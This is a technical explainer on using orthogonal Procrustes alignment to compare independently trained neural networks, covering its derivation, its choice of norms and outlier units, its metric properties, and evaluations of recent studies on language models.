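# Comparing independently trained networks with orthogonal Procrustes alignment: does the Frobenius norm mislead when a few units dominate?

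## What does it mean to compare two networks up to a rotation?

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment compares two tables of numbers that may describe the same objects in different coordinates. It finds the rotation or reflection that brings one table as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining mismatch. It does not stretch or shrink either table. Machine-learning researchers use it to ask whether two separately trained neural networks represent their data in the same way.

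A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit, or neuron. If we run a thousand images through a network and record the activations of 512 units at one layer, we get a table called an activation matrix, with a thousand rows, one per image, and 512 columns, one per unit. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the same layout. From here on, X is the activation matrix of one network and Y that of another, for the same inputs in the same order.

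Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that there is no reason to expect the difference between X and Y to be meaningful, because the order of the columns is usually arbitrary. Training starts from random weights, and nothing ties unit 17 of one run to unit 17 of the next. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), which moves the final classifying layer of one network into another, treats direct comparison as ill-defined until both networks share a coordinate system. Reordered units are the mildest form of the problem, since two networks may also spread the same information over their units in different mixtures.

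### Two units, turned and turned back

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two linear layers. For a numerical version of their example, suppose a layer of two units outputs (5, 0) for one input and (0, 5) for another. The next layer multiplies the first unit by 2 and the second by 1 and adds the results, which gives 10 for the first input and 5 for the second.

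Multiplying each of those activation rows by the matrix R, whose rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), gives (3, 4) and (−4, 3). R is an orthogonal matrix that rotates every vector by about 53 degrees without changing lengths or the angles between vectors, and its transpose Rᵀ reverses the rotation. If we also multiply the next layer's weights (2, 1) by Rᵀ, they become (0.4, 2.2), and the outputs are 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 2.2 = 10 and −4 × 0.4 + 3 × 2.2 = 5. The network's behaviour is unchanged on these inputs and all others.

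Subtracting Y directly from X leaves entries of (2, −4) and (4, 2). The square root of the sum of their squares is about 6.3, compared with about 7.1 for X alone, so by this measure the two networks have little in common. If we first multiply Y by Rᵀ, the difference is exactly zero. In practice R is unknown, so the Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that makes X − YQ as small as possible. With the usual measure of size, a direct formula gives Q.

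### Where the freedom ends

The example worked because everything in it was linear. Most layers also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and a very common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU doesn't change the original activations, but it turns the rotated (−4, 3) into (0, 3), which raises the output for that input from 5 to 6.6. New weights could give the right outputs for these two inputs, but if we add a third with original activations (5, 5), no choice of weights gives the right output for all three.

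Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear maps can pass through each common nonlinearity. For ReLU, the only such maps reorder the units and rescale each by a positive factor. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, they can only reorder the units.

Retraining the rest of the network does not restore accuracy after a layer is rotated either. Brown and colleagues took a small image network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. They randomly rotated its first layer just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same for each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell sharply, about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights. Godfrey and colleagues ran a similar test and, as a control, also tried random reorderings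 of the units with positive rescaling, which did much less damage than random rotations.

In a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, the residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes. The residual stream is a running vector to which each block adds its output, and from which each block takes its input through a linear map. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Write a block as W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinear part. Suppose we rotate x to Qx and replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ. The two rotations cancel, so σ receives the same input as before. Replacing W_out with QW_out then rotates the block's output so that it can be added to the rotated stream.

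Whether a whole transformer can be rotated without changing its outputs depends on the normalisation step between blocks. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that applying one rotation throughout leaves the outputs unchanged if that step is RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length, up to a constant. LayerNorm first subtracts the average over all units, which singles out the direction in which every unit has the same value, and later multiplies each unit by its own learned scale. The subtraction and the scaling are both linear, so *SliceGPT* folds them into the neighbouring weights and rotates what is left. Where such scales stay in place, they fix the axes, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes.

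*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested random rotations on a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation had no preferred axes. The rotations changed the test loss, which was about 3.02, by less than a change of random seed does. Yet a few coordinates in such models still carry values far larger than the rest, even though nothing in the architecture favours them.

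### What each kind of comparison throws away

Although a ReLU layer is not free to rotate, we compare ReLU layers up to rotation mostly because ignoring only permutations (reorderings of the units) is too strict. That comparison discards the units' labels and keeps everything else, including what each unit responds to, but separately trained networks are not shuffled copies of each other. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, allowing only a reordering and positive rescaling in between. At most layers accuracy fell by less than about 10%, a good result, but an unrestricted linear map did clearly better. Brown and colleagues found that the best unit-to-unit match between two networks hardly improved as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except at the narrowest widths, trained pairs matched worse than untrained ones.

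At the other extreme, a comparison can ignore every invertible linear map, including stretching and shearing. The reason for doing so is that a following linear layer could undo any such map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) raised two objections in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. One is that such a score is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because it is then the same for every activation matrix of full rank, whatever the networks have learned.

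Their other objection bears more directly on outliers. Ignoring all linear maps amounts to whitening both activation matrices, rescaling them so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated. This erases the difference between high-variance and low-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues showed that networks trained from different random starts have similar directions of highest variance, and argued that this similarity is worth measuring. A score that ignores all linear maps cannot distinguish two networks that match only in their high-variance directions from two that match only in their low-variance ones.

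Rotation sits between the two. It preserves the distance and angle between every pair of inputs but discards which unit does what. Sometimes that information matters. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", where rotating the axes away makes no sense. Kornblith and colleagues also use training to argue for ignoring rotations. With plain gradient descent and random starting weights that favour no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training paths the same. The argument does not extend to Adam, a widely used optimiser. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that rotating a network's parameters, training with Adam and rotating back gives a different model from training without the rotation.

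Rotation is well justified for the residual stream and more of a practical compromise elsewhere. Its main advantage over whitening is that it preserves the size of directions, which is also why outliers are a concern.

### Centring and scaling

Centring is one of two adjustments usually made before the fit. It subtracts each column's mean, so that a constant offset in a unit does not count as a difference between networks. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) uses centring to align separately trained image-and-text models and finds that it mainly improves the agreement between individual points. Leaving it out hardly changed matching at the level of whole classes.

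Scaling divides the whole activation matrix by a single number, its overall size, so that two networks don't look different only because one has uniformly larger activations. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) centres and scales the activations, finds the rotation, then fits and reports one overall scale factor, so a reader can spot a change that is only in the size of the activations.

Dividing every unit by the same number does not change their relative sizes, however. A column a hundred times larger than the others before scaling is still a hundred times larger afterwards, and it largely determines the divisor. Rescaling each unit separately would even them out, but Kornblith and colleagues observe that a score unchanged by both rotation and separate rescaling of units is unchanged by every invertible linear map, which brings back the problems of whitening.

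### Five sizes for one residual

The rotation leaves a residual matrix, X − YQ, which a norm reduces to a single number. For example, the residual A for four inputs and two units could have rows (4, 3), (4, −3), (−4, 3) and (−4, −3).

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For A, the squares add up to 100, so the norm is 10. The Procrustes distance is the smallest Frobenius norm of the difference between the two networks' matrices when one of them is multiplied by any orthogonal matrix Q.

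Two other norms, the spectral and the nuclear, are defined using singular values. A matrix maps the vectors of length 1 to an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The columns of A are perpendicular, so its singular values are the column lengths, 8 and 6. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 8, and the nuclear norm is their sum, 14. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is again √(64 + 36) = 10.

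The remaining two norms work input by input. Every row of A has length 5. The row-sum norm, written ℓ2,1, adds up the row lengths and gives 20. Jasa, Bergmann and colleagues call it the robust norm in *Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices* (2025), because minimising it favours aligning most points well, even if a few are badly mismatched. The maximum-row norm takes the length of the longest row, which corresponds to the worst-aligned input, and gives 5. It is also called the two-to-infinity norm, and *The two-to-infinity norm and singular subspace geometry* (2017) shows that it can be far smaller than the spectral norm when a matrix has many more rows than columns.

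A second residual, B, has rows (7, 0), (−7, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). All of its error is in one unit, and nearly all of that error comes from two inputs.

| Norm of the residual | A (error spread out) | B (error concentrated) |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 10 | 10 |
| Spectral | 8 | 10 |
| Nuclear | 14 | 10 |
| Row-sum (ℓ2,1) | 20 | 16 |
| Maximum-row (two-to-infinity) | 5 | 7 |

The two residuals are equally bad by the Frobenius norm. B is worse by the spectral and maximum-row norms, and A is worse by the nuclear and row-sum norms. Jasa and colleagues point out more generally that the Frobenius norm cannot distinguish a few badly aligned directions among many perfect ones from moderate error in all of them. They still consider it a reasonable choice for detecting small errors scattered everywhere. Whether it suits trained networks depends on what their activations look like.

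Elhage and colleagues cite reports of coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment minimises a sum of squared differences, so one such unit can contribute as much to the total as 400 ordinary ones. It could therefore distort the reported mismatch, the fitted rotation, or both.

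## How is the Procrustes fit computed, and what does its distance report?

One short calculation gives both the best rotation and the distance that remains after applying it. The two results use different parts of the same matrix, so an oversized unit can affect them differently.

### Deriving the rotation

We want the orthogonal matrix Q that makes ‖X − YQ‖² as small as possible, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Kornblith and colleagues set out the steps in an appendix. The square of a difference expands much as it does for ordinary numbers:

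‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖YQ‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ)

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a square matrix. Here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in X and YQ. Since Q does not change the length of any row of Y, ‖YQ‖² equals ‖Y‖² for every Q. Only the last term depends on Q, so the largest trace gives the smallest residual.

The next step uses the matrix YᵀX, which has one row per unit of Y and one column per unit of X. Each entry measures how strongly a unit in one network varies together with a unit in the other. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this matrix as YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. It follows that XᵀY = VΣUᵀ. Moving the first matrix in a product to the end leaves the trace unchanged, so

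tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(VΣUᵀQ) = tr(ΣUᵀQV) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …

where z₁₁, z₂₂ and so on are the diagonal entries of Z = UᵀQV. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. Singular values are never negative. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of Z is 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving UᵀQV = I gives **Q = UVᵀ**.

At that point the trace is σ₁ + σ₂ + …, the nuclear norm of YᵀX, written ‖YᵀX‖_*. Putting it back into the expansion gives the squared Procrustes distance:

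d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖_*

If we first scale X and Y to Frobenius norm 1, this becomes d² = 2 − 2s, where s is the Procrustes similarity.

The rotation Q is computed from U and V alone, and the similarity depends only on the sum of the singular values. But the individual singular values also indicate how strongly the data constrain each part of Q. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, point out that the fit worsens faster when we disturb directions with larger singular values. If a singular value is zero, disturbing its directions does not worsen the fit, so more than one Q can be optimal.

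The order of the factors is easy to get wrong. In the supplement to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) start from the SVD of XᵀY, for which the answer is VUᵀ. The lemma is printed with UVᵀ, although its proof arrives at VUᵀ. Code that followed the printed lemma would apply the inverse rotation.

Q can also be a reflection. Harvey and colleagues allow reflections because relabelling units can require one; swapping two units does, for example. Restricting Q to rotations requires flipping the sign of the smallest singular value whenever the determinant of YᵀX is negative, which lowers the maximum trace by twice that value.

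### A worked example

Suppose two networks, each with a layer of two units, process the same four inputs. Subtracting the mean activations, (7, 1) for X and (4, 4) for Y, gives the centred columns below.

| Input | X, raw | Y, raw | X, centred | Y, centred | YQ | X − YQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (14, 1) | (7, 8) | (7, 0) | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−7, 0) | (−3, −4) | (−5, 0) | (−2, 0) |
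| 3 | (7, 2) | (0, 7) | (0, 1) | (−4, 3) | (0, 5) | (0, −4) |
| 4 | (7, 0) | (8, 1) | (0, −1) | (4, −3) | (0, −5) | (0, 4) |

Multiplying the centred matrices gives YᵀX, with rows (42, −8) and (56, 6). For example, the 42 is 3 × 7 + (−3) × (−7). The two columns of this matrix are perpendicular, so we can find the SVD by hand. The singular values are the column lengths, 70 and 10. Dividing each column by its length gives U, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and V is the identity. Q = UVᵀ therefore equals U, and multiplying Y by Q gives the YQ column in the table.

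The squared norms of X and Y are both 100, and the nuclear norm of YᵀX is 80. The squared distance is 100 + 100 − 160 = 40, which matches the sum of squares in the last column, so d is about 6.3. Without rotation, d would be about 10.2. The similarity is 80 / (10 × 10) = 0.8, so after scaling both matrices to norm 1, the squared distance is 0.4 and the distance is about 0.63.

The rotation lines up the axes perfectly here. The mismatch remains because X has 98% of its variance in one direction while Y splits its variance equally between two, and a rotation cannot stretch or shrink directions. Similarity can therefore be low even when the fit finds a good rotation.

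### Large layers and unequal widths

For m inputs and n units, computing YᵀX takes on the order of mn² operations, and its SVD takes on the order of n³. With 10,000 inputs and 512 units, that is about 2.6 billion and 134 million operations, which a modern computer can do quickly. Adding inputs lengthens the multiplication but not the SVD.

A convolutional layer, common in image networks, has a grid of positions with several channels at each position. Treating every combination of position and channel as its own unit gives 65,536 columns for a 16 × 16 grid with 256 channels, and it lets the fit mix different positions in the image. Williams and colleagues instead treat each position as a separate row and rotate only the 256 channels. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the distance computed the first way was still rising when they had used all 10,000 test images, while the distance computed the second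 way settled sooner. More flexible fits generally need more inputs because they can match accidental patterns in a small sample.

The two layers may also have different widths, and then no square matrix Q maps one onto the other. Williams and colleagues suggest either reducing both to a common width by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of highest variance, or adding columns of zeros to the narrower one. Harvey and colleagues showed that neither step is necessary, because the formula for d² uses only the two norms and the nuclear norm of YᵀX, which are defined for any widths. This gives the same result as zero-padding, whereas principal component analysis can discard part of a representation before the comparison. Khosla and Williams use the nuclear-norm definition in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) for the same reason.

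### From psychometrics to neural networks

Peter Schönemann published the SVD solution in *Psychometrika* in 1966. The same fit later became a basic tool of statistical shape analysis, which compares, for example, the anatomy of different species. In 1977 David Kendall defined the shape of a set of landmark points as what remains after removing their position, rotation and overall size. When we compare neural networks, each input is a landmark and its activations are the coordinates.

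Machine translation researchers came to use the method through word vectors, lists of numbers that a model learns to represent words from text in one language. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used a dictionary to fit an unrestricted linear map from one language's vectors to another's. Smith and colleagues argued that the map should be orthogonal. They reasoned that if a matrix W takes English words to Italian ones, its transpose should take them back, and both can hold for every word only if W is orthogonal. A single SVD then gives the map, as Mikel Artetxe and colleagues had independently proposed.

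Smith and colleagues fitted the orthogonal map on 5,000 word pairs and tested it on 1,500 others. It placed the correct Italian word nearest for 36.9% of English words, compared with 33.8% for the unrestricted map. The 43% reported in their abstract also relies on correcting for words that turn up too often as nearest neighbours and dropping the directions with the smallest singular values. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which amounts to whitening both sets of vectors before rotating, scored 36.1%, so skipping the whitening helped only slightly.

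The gap was far larger with a poor dictionary. When Smith and colleagues replaced the 5,000 pairs with about 47,000 strings spelled identically in both languages, the unrestricted map fell to 1%. CCA reached 29%, and the orthogonal map with both refinements reached 40%. An orthogonal map has much less freedom to fit bad pairs.

They also scaled every word vector to length 1, so no single word could dominate the fit. Scaling a whole activation matrix by one number does not prevent an input with a very long activation vector from dominating.

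Kornblith and colleagues applied the derivation to network comparison in 2019, though they tested other scores in their experiments. They favoured linear CKA, which sums the squares of the singular values of YᵀX, whereas Procrustes sums the singular values themselves. In 2021, Williams and colleagues used the Procrustes fit to build distances that behave like distances in ordinary space.

### What the triangle inequality buys

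A distance is a metric if it is symmetric, is zero only between things we count as the same, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Williams and colleagues proved that the Procrustes distance is a metric if we count networks that differ only by a rotation or reflection as the same.

The proof of the triangle inequality takes a few lines. Let A be the best orthogonal matrix for taking a third network Z to X, and B the best one for taking Y to Z. Applying B and then A is itself an orthogonal transformation of Y, though perhaps not the best one for reaching X. Hence

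d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YBA‖ ≤ ‖X − ZA‖ + ‖ZA − YBA‖ = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y)

The last step works because multiplying by A does not change the norm of Z − YB. The same argument holds for any norm that stays the same when we rotate the rows of a matrix. Examples are the spectral norm and the ℓ2,1 norm, which sums the Euclidean lengths of the rows, and rotation preserves those lengths. However, the SVD formula for Q does not carry over to either norm.

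The distance is useful for comparing many networks at once because two networks that are each close to a third cannot be far from each other. Clustering and nearest-neighbour methods depend on this property, which the simple dissimilarity 1 − s lacks. Suppose network B has a similarity of 0.94 with both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.77. Then 1 − s gives a distance of 0.23 from A to C directly, but only 0.12 through B.

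Williams and colleagues found such violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks, compared at their first layers. Using 1 − s in place of a true metric also changed the clustering tree for the brain regions. With a metric, the team could place every region or network as a point in a Euclidean space of about 20 dimensions. In that space, 95% of the distances were within about 5% of the originals for the brain regions and within about 10% for the networks.

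### The same distance without a rotation

There is a second way to compute the Procrustes distance that never looks for Q. For each network we form a kernel matrix, K_X = XXᵀ or K_Y = YYᵀ, which has one row and one column per input. Each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activation vectors, so the matrix records how the network relates its inputs to one another. Harvey and colleagues proved that the Procrustes distance between X and Y equals the Bures distance between K_X and K_Y, a measure familiar from quantum information theory:

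d² = tr K_X + tr K_Y − 2 tr[(K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½]

The first two terms are ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖². For the third, the singular values of YᵀX are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX. That matrix and the one inside the outer square root both have the same nonzero eigenvalues as K_X K_Y. In the worked example these eigenvalues are 4,900 and 100, whose square roots are again 70 and 10.

Because of this equality, the distance depends on each network only through the relations among its inputs. It is zero exactly when every pair of inputs is the same distance apart in both networks. An outlier unit also has no special status in the score, because rotating a network can spread one huge unit over hundreds of ordinary-looking ones without changing XXᵀ or any Procrustes distance to that network. The score depends on how much variance lies along a direction, whether or not that direction coincides with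 a single unit.

### What a small distance implies about decoding

Similarity in how two networks relate inputs to one another may not matter for what the networks can do. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connected the two by comparing what linear decoders predict about the inputs from each network's activations. A target z has one number per input, such as the brightness of each image, and a decoder predicts it by a weighted sum of activations, Xw. They choose w to maximize the prediction's overlap with the target, minus a penalty, and choose weights v for Y in the same way. They then average the squared difference between the two predictions over many targets.

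The result applies to the ordinary Procrustes distance only under a particular normalisation. Both matrices must be centred and scaled to Frobenius norm 1. On the decoding side, this corresponds to penalising the squared size of the weights in proportion to the network's total variance. The targets must also be uncorrelated from one input to the next and have equal variance, as random labels would. Under these conditions,

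d⁴ / r ≤ average squared difference ≤ (4d² − d⁴) / r

where r is the participation ratio of the difference between the two kernel matrices. It estimates how many directions that difference is spread over, and with this scaling it is at least 2. In the worked example, d² is 0.4 and r is 2, so the bounds are 0.08 and 0.72. The actual average is 0.46.

A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small average difference between predictions. The reverse holds only when r is small. If d² is 1, the average difference lies between 0.5 and 1.5 for r = 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 for r = 50. Two networks can have a large Procrustes distance and still support nearly the same predictions on average if their differences are spread over many directions.

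However, the guarantee covers much less than we could decode. With this penalty, the decoder shrinks each part of the target according to the share of variance in the matching direction. In the worked example, one possible target is 1 for the third input, −1 for the fourth and 0 for the others. The second unit of X equals this target exactly but has only 2% of the variance, so the decoder returns the target at 2% of its size, compared with 50% from Y. Ordinary regression, which has no penalty, would recover the target perfectly from either network. When a few directions hold most of the variance, the bound mainly concerns those directions.

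For ridge regression, the more common penalised decoder, the bound uses the Procrustes distance between partly whitened activations. We therefore cannot apply it to a published distance computed from activations that were only centred and scaled.

### One name, several scores

Papers report the result of this fit in several incompatible ways. *Geometric Stability* (2026) defines Procrustes similarity as 1 minus the squared residual divided by the sum of the two squared norms, which equals s. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes the angle whose cosine is s, divides it by π/2 and subtracts the result from 1. Klabunde and colleagues note that other work uses the squared distance. The quantity s is also called "normalised Bures similarity", and it is the cosine of the "Riemannian shape distance".

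All of these convert into one another if the study centred the data and scaled both matrices to norm 1. Angles are in radians.

| Reported quantity | Formula | Value if s = 0.8 | Obeys the triangle inequality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes similarity | s | 0.80 | Not a distance |
| Procrustes distance | √(2 − 2s) | 0.63 | Yes |
| Squared distance | 2 − 2s | 0.40 | No |
| Half the squared distance | 1 − s | 0.20 | No |
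| Squared residual after also fitting a scale factor | 1 − s² | 0.36 | No |
| Angular distance | arccos s | 0.64 | Yes |
| Angular similarity score | 1 − (2/π) arccos s | 0.59 | Not a distance |

In the row with a scale factor, Y may be rotated and uniformly resized. It then accounts for a fraction s² of the variance in X, so a similarity of s = 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

The differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion. A reported similarity of 0.80 could be s itself or an angular score, in which case s is about 0.95. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) collected code from the repositories of published papers and found that this is a general problem, because measures that share a name often give different scores.

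To recover s from a distance between unscaled matrices, a reader also needs the norms of both matrices. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, note that the plain Procrustes distance, unlike the angular distance, changes with the overall scale of the activations. Harvey and colleagues sometimes divide the plain distance by the square root of the number of inputs times the number of units, so that it approaches a fixed value as either number grows.

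## What has the fit shown about independently trained networks?

Separately trained networks usually look unrelated in their raw coordinates and much more alike after one fitted rotation. Researchers have found this in language models, text-embedding models and image networks. But how alike the networks look after the rotation depends heavily on the test. One recent paper reports both a near-perfect and a mediocre result for the same rotations.

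### One dictionary, nine training runs

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m that started from different random seeds. Pythia-70m is a small open language model with six layers and a residual stream of 512 units. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which is a learned dictionary of features, on one run's residual stream. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each active feature.

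McCann then applied this dictionary to the other runs. The score was explained variance, which is 1 minus the squared error of the rebuilt vectors divided by the variance of the originals. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and always guessing the average vector scores 0. The average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across points in the network, and was negative from the end of the third block onward. McCann next fitted one orthogonal matrix for each pair of runs at each point, and rotated the activations before passing them to the dictionary. The averages rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

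If two runs share features, the same feature should also fire on the same words in both. McCann checked this by measuring each feature's strength at every position in both runs' activations and correlating the two sets of values. Rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. Even at 0.44, a feature's strength in one run linearly predicts only about a fifth of the variance in its strength in the other.

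These two results are compatible because explained variance compares each rebuilt vector with the vector that went into the dictionary, not with the first run's activations for the same word. A dictionary can therefore score well on any vectors with roughly the right spread, whatever inputs they came from. In one of McCann's controls, which used a tiny transformer trained on bracket sequences, random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, although they carried no information about any input. Rotated activations from other runs scored about 0.98 to 0.99.

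Most of the recovery could therefore come from aligning the high-variance directions of the two runs. The firing correlation is better evidence on shared features, and it suggests a real but partial match. McCann attributes the shortfall to a small non-rotational part of the mapping, mostly near the output, but the correlations seem too low for that part to be small.

Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with a rotation between runs. McCann trained a separate dictionary on each run and compared their decoder directions without rotating anything. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but a decoder writes into the same space that its encoder reads. If a random rotation of 512 dimensions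 separated the runs, the best of 4,096 candidate directions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.16. The high cosines could arise if the dictionaries started training from identical random weights and many directions stayed close to where they began. Someone would need to check this before treating the cosines as evidence about features.

### Is the fitted rotation random?

McCann goes further and argues that the fitted matrices are uniform random draws from all possible rotations. One piece of evidence is their distance from the identity matrix, which averages 31.99 in the Frobenius norm, where a random rotation of 512 dimensions would give about 32. The squared distance is

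‖Q − I‖² = 2 × 512 − 2 tr Q

so the distance is 32 whenever the diagonal entries of Q add up to zero. Moving every unit one place along, and the last unit to the front, gives exactly 32 without any randomness. McCann did check for reorderings and found that the nearest one was still 29.6 away, about as far as for a random rotation. This rules out simple relabelling, but plenty of other orderly matrices also have a diagonal that sums to zero.

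The distance does show when two sets of coordinates are related. McCann measured a distance of 16.8 between the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single training run, and rotation raised the dictionary's score from −0.86 to 0.73.

The other evidence comes from the eigenvalues of the fitted matrices. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on the unit circle, and those of a large random rotation are spread almost evenly around it. McCann pooled 28,672 eigenvalues from the fitted matrices and compared them with 5,120 from random rotations, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance would produce one at least as large. The gap was 0.0027 and the p-value was 1.000.

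The test assumes independent draws, but the eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix repel one another, which spaces them more evenly than independent draws would be. With this many independent draws, we would expect a gap of about 0.013 even if both sets came from the same distribution. The observed gap is five times smaller, so the assumption has failed and the p-value has no clear meaning. McCann also ran the test on each matrix separately to deal with the dependence, but this does not remove it, because the dependence is between eigenvalues of the same matrix. The one-place shift would also pass the test, because its eigenvalues are perfectly evenly spaced.

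In directions where both networks have almost no variance, the data hardly constrain Q, so sampling noise or rounding error determines the rest. McCann notes that activations before the first block are "extremely low-rank", so much of Q would look random there even if the two runs had closely related coordinates. A fairer test would use only the directions in which the data constrain Q well.

It is also unclear how much we could learn from a random Q. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) includes a proof that rotating either network's activations changes the structure of the fitted matrix but not the residual. The structure of Q therefore depends on the coordinates each run ended up with, whereas the residual depends on what the two runs share. McCann's results show that the runs' coordinates are too different for direct comparison to be useful, but they don't establish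 that the rotation is uniformly random.

### The steering vectors stayed unrotated

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. McCann built three steering vectors from one Pythia run, each by subtracting the average activations for one set of sentences from the average for another, such as negative sentences from positive ones. When added unchanged to another run, the vectors moved the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run.

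McCann calls this "inverted" transfer. However, the measure used, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how far the probabilities move but not in which direction, so the vectors may simply have disrupted the second model.

McCann's steering tests used only unrotated vectors. The paper nonetheless lists the prediction that rotated vectors will transfer as "confirmed qualitatively", and its abstract presents the fit as a way to transfer steering vectors between runs. The tests support the weaker claim that unrotated vectors behave differently in another run.

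### Models with no language in common

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, put rotated activations back into a running model. They used the Goldfish models, each trained on text in a single language. The nine main models each have 125 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768. An audit found that at most 0.1% of the lines in the non-English training sets were English, so the models had very little chance to learn from each other's languages.

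For each pair of languages, the team collected about 5,000 translated sentences, averaged each sentence's activations into one vector, and fitted the rotation on four-fifths of the sentence pairs. To test it, they rotated a sentence's vector and found the nearest sentence vector in the other language by cosine similarity. At the final layer, the nearest sentence was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a rotation. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers, reaching 98.1% for English–French, 98.7% for English–Russian, and 92.2% for the more distant pair English–Arabic, each at its best layer.

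Yet the rotated vectors are not close to their targets. For four language pairs at layer 8, the residual's Frobenius norm was 0.79 to 0.93 times the target's. If both activation matrices had the same norm, the Procrustes similarity s would be only 0.57 to 0.69. This is nearly the reverse of McCann's case, where reconstruction was excellent and the finer match was modest.

To see where the error lay, Zhou and colleagues calculated an effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix's squared size is spread over. It was 43 to 67 for the target activations but 147 to 246 for the residual. Between 88% and 93% of the squared residual lay outside the target's ten leading directions, and 68% to 74% lay outside its leading fifty. The rotation therefore matched the main directions fairly well and left small errors in many others. Such errors are unlikely to push a sentence towards any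 particular wrong translation, which probably explains why retrieval can be so good despite the large total error.

The team suggests that the residual may be harmless because it lies in directions the model does not use. Low variance alone does not show this, since a low-variance direction can still matter to later layers. In earlier work on image networks, *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a principal component did not correspond directly to how much information it carried.

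Two more flexible maps, an unrestricted linear map with an added constant and a small neural network, reduced the error but made retrieval worse. Both were fitted to minimise squared error.

| Map at the final layer | Mean squared error | Correct translation found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.258 | 0.2% |
| Rotation | 0.689 | 88.7% |
| Linear map plus constant | 0.439 | 81.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.456 | 80.9% |

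A free map can lower the squared error by shrinking the directions it predicts badly. Shrinking only those directions also changes the angles between sentence vectors, which retrieval relies on. So the map with the smallest Frobenius error was not the most useful, even for the simple task of finding the nearest sentence.

### Putting a rotated fact into another model

The team then tested whether a second model could use the rotated activations. They gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its activations at the country's name. Next, they gave a model of another language a prompt about a different country. At that country's name, they replaced the model's own activations with the rotated ones, from some starting layer to the last. If the German model then favours the German name for Paris, the rotated activations carried some information about France.

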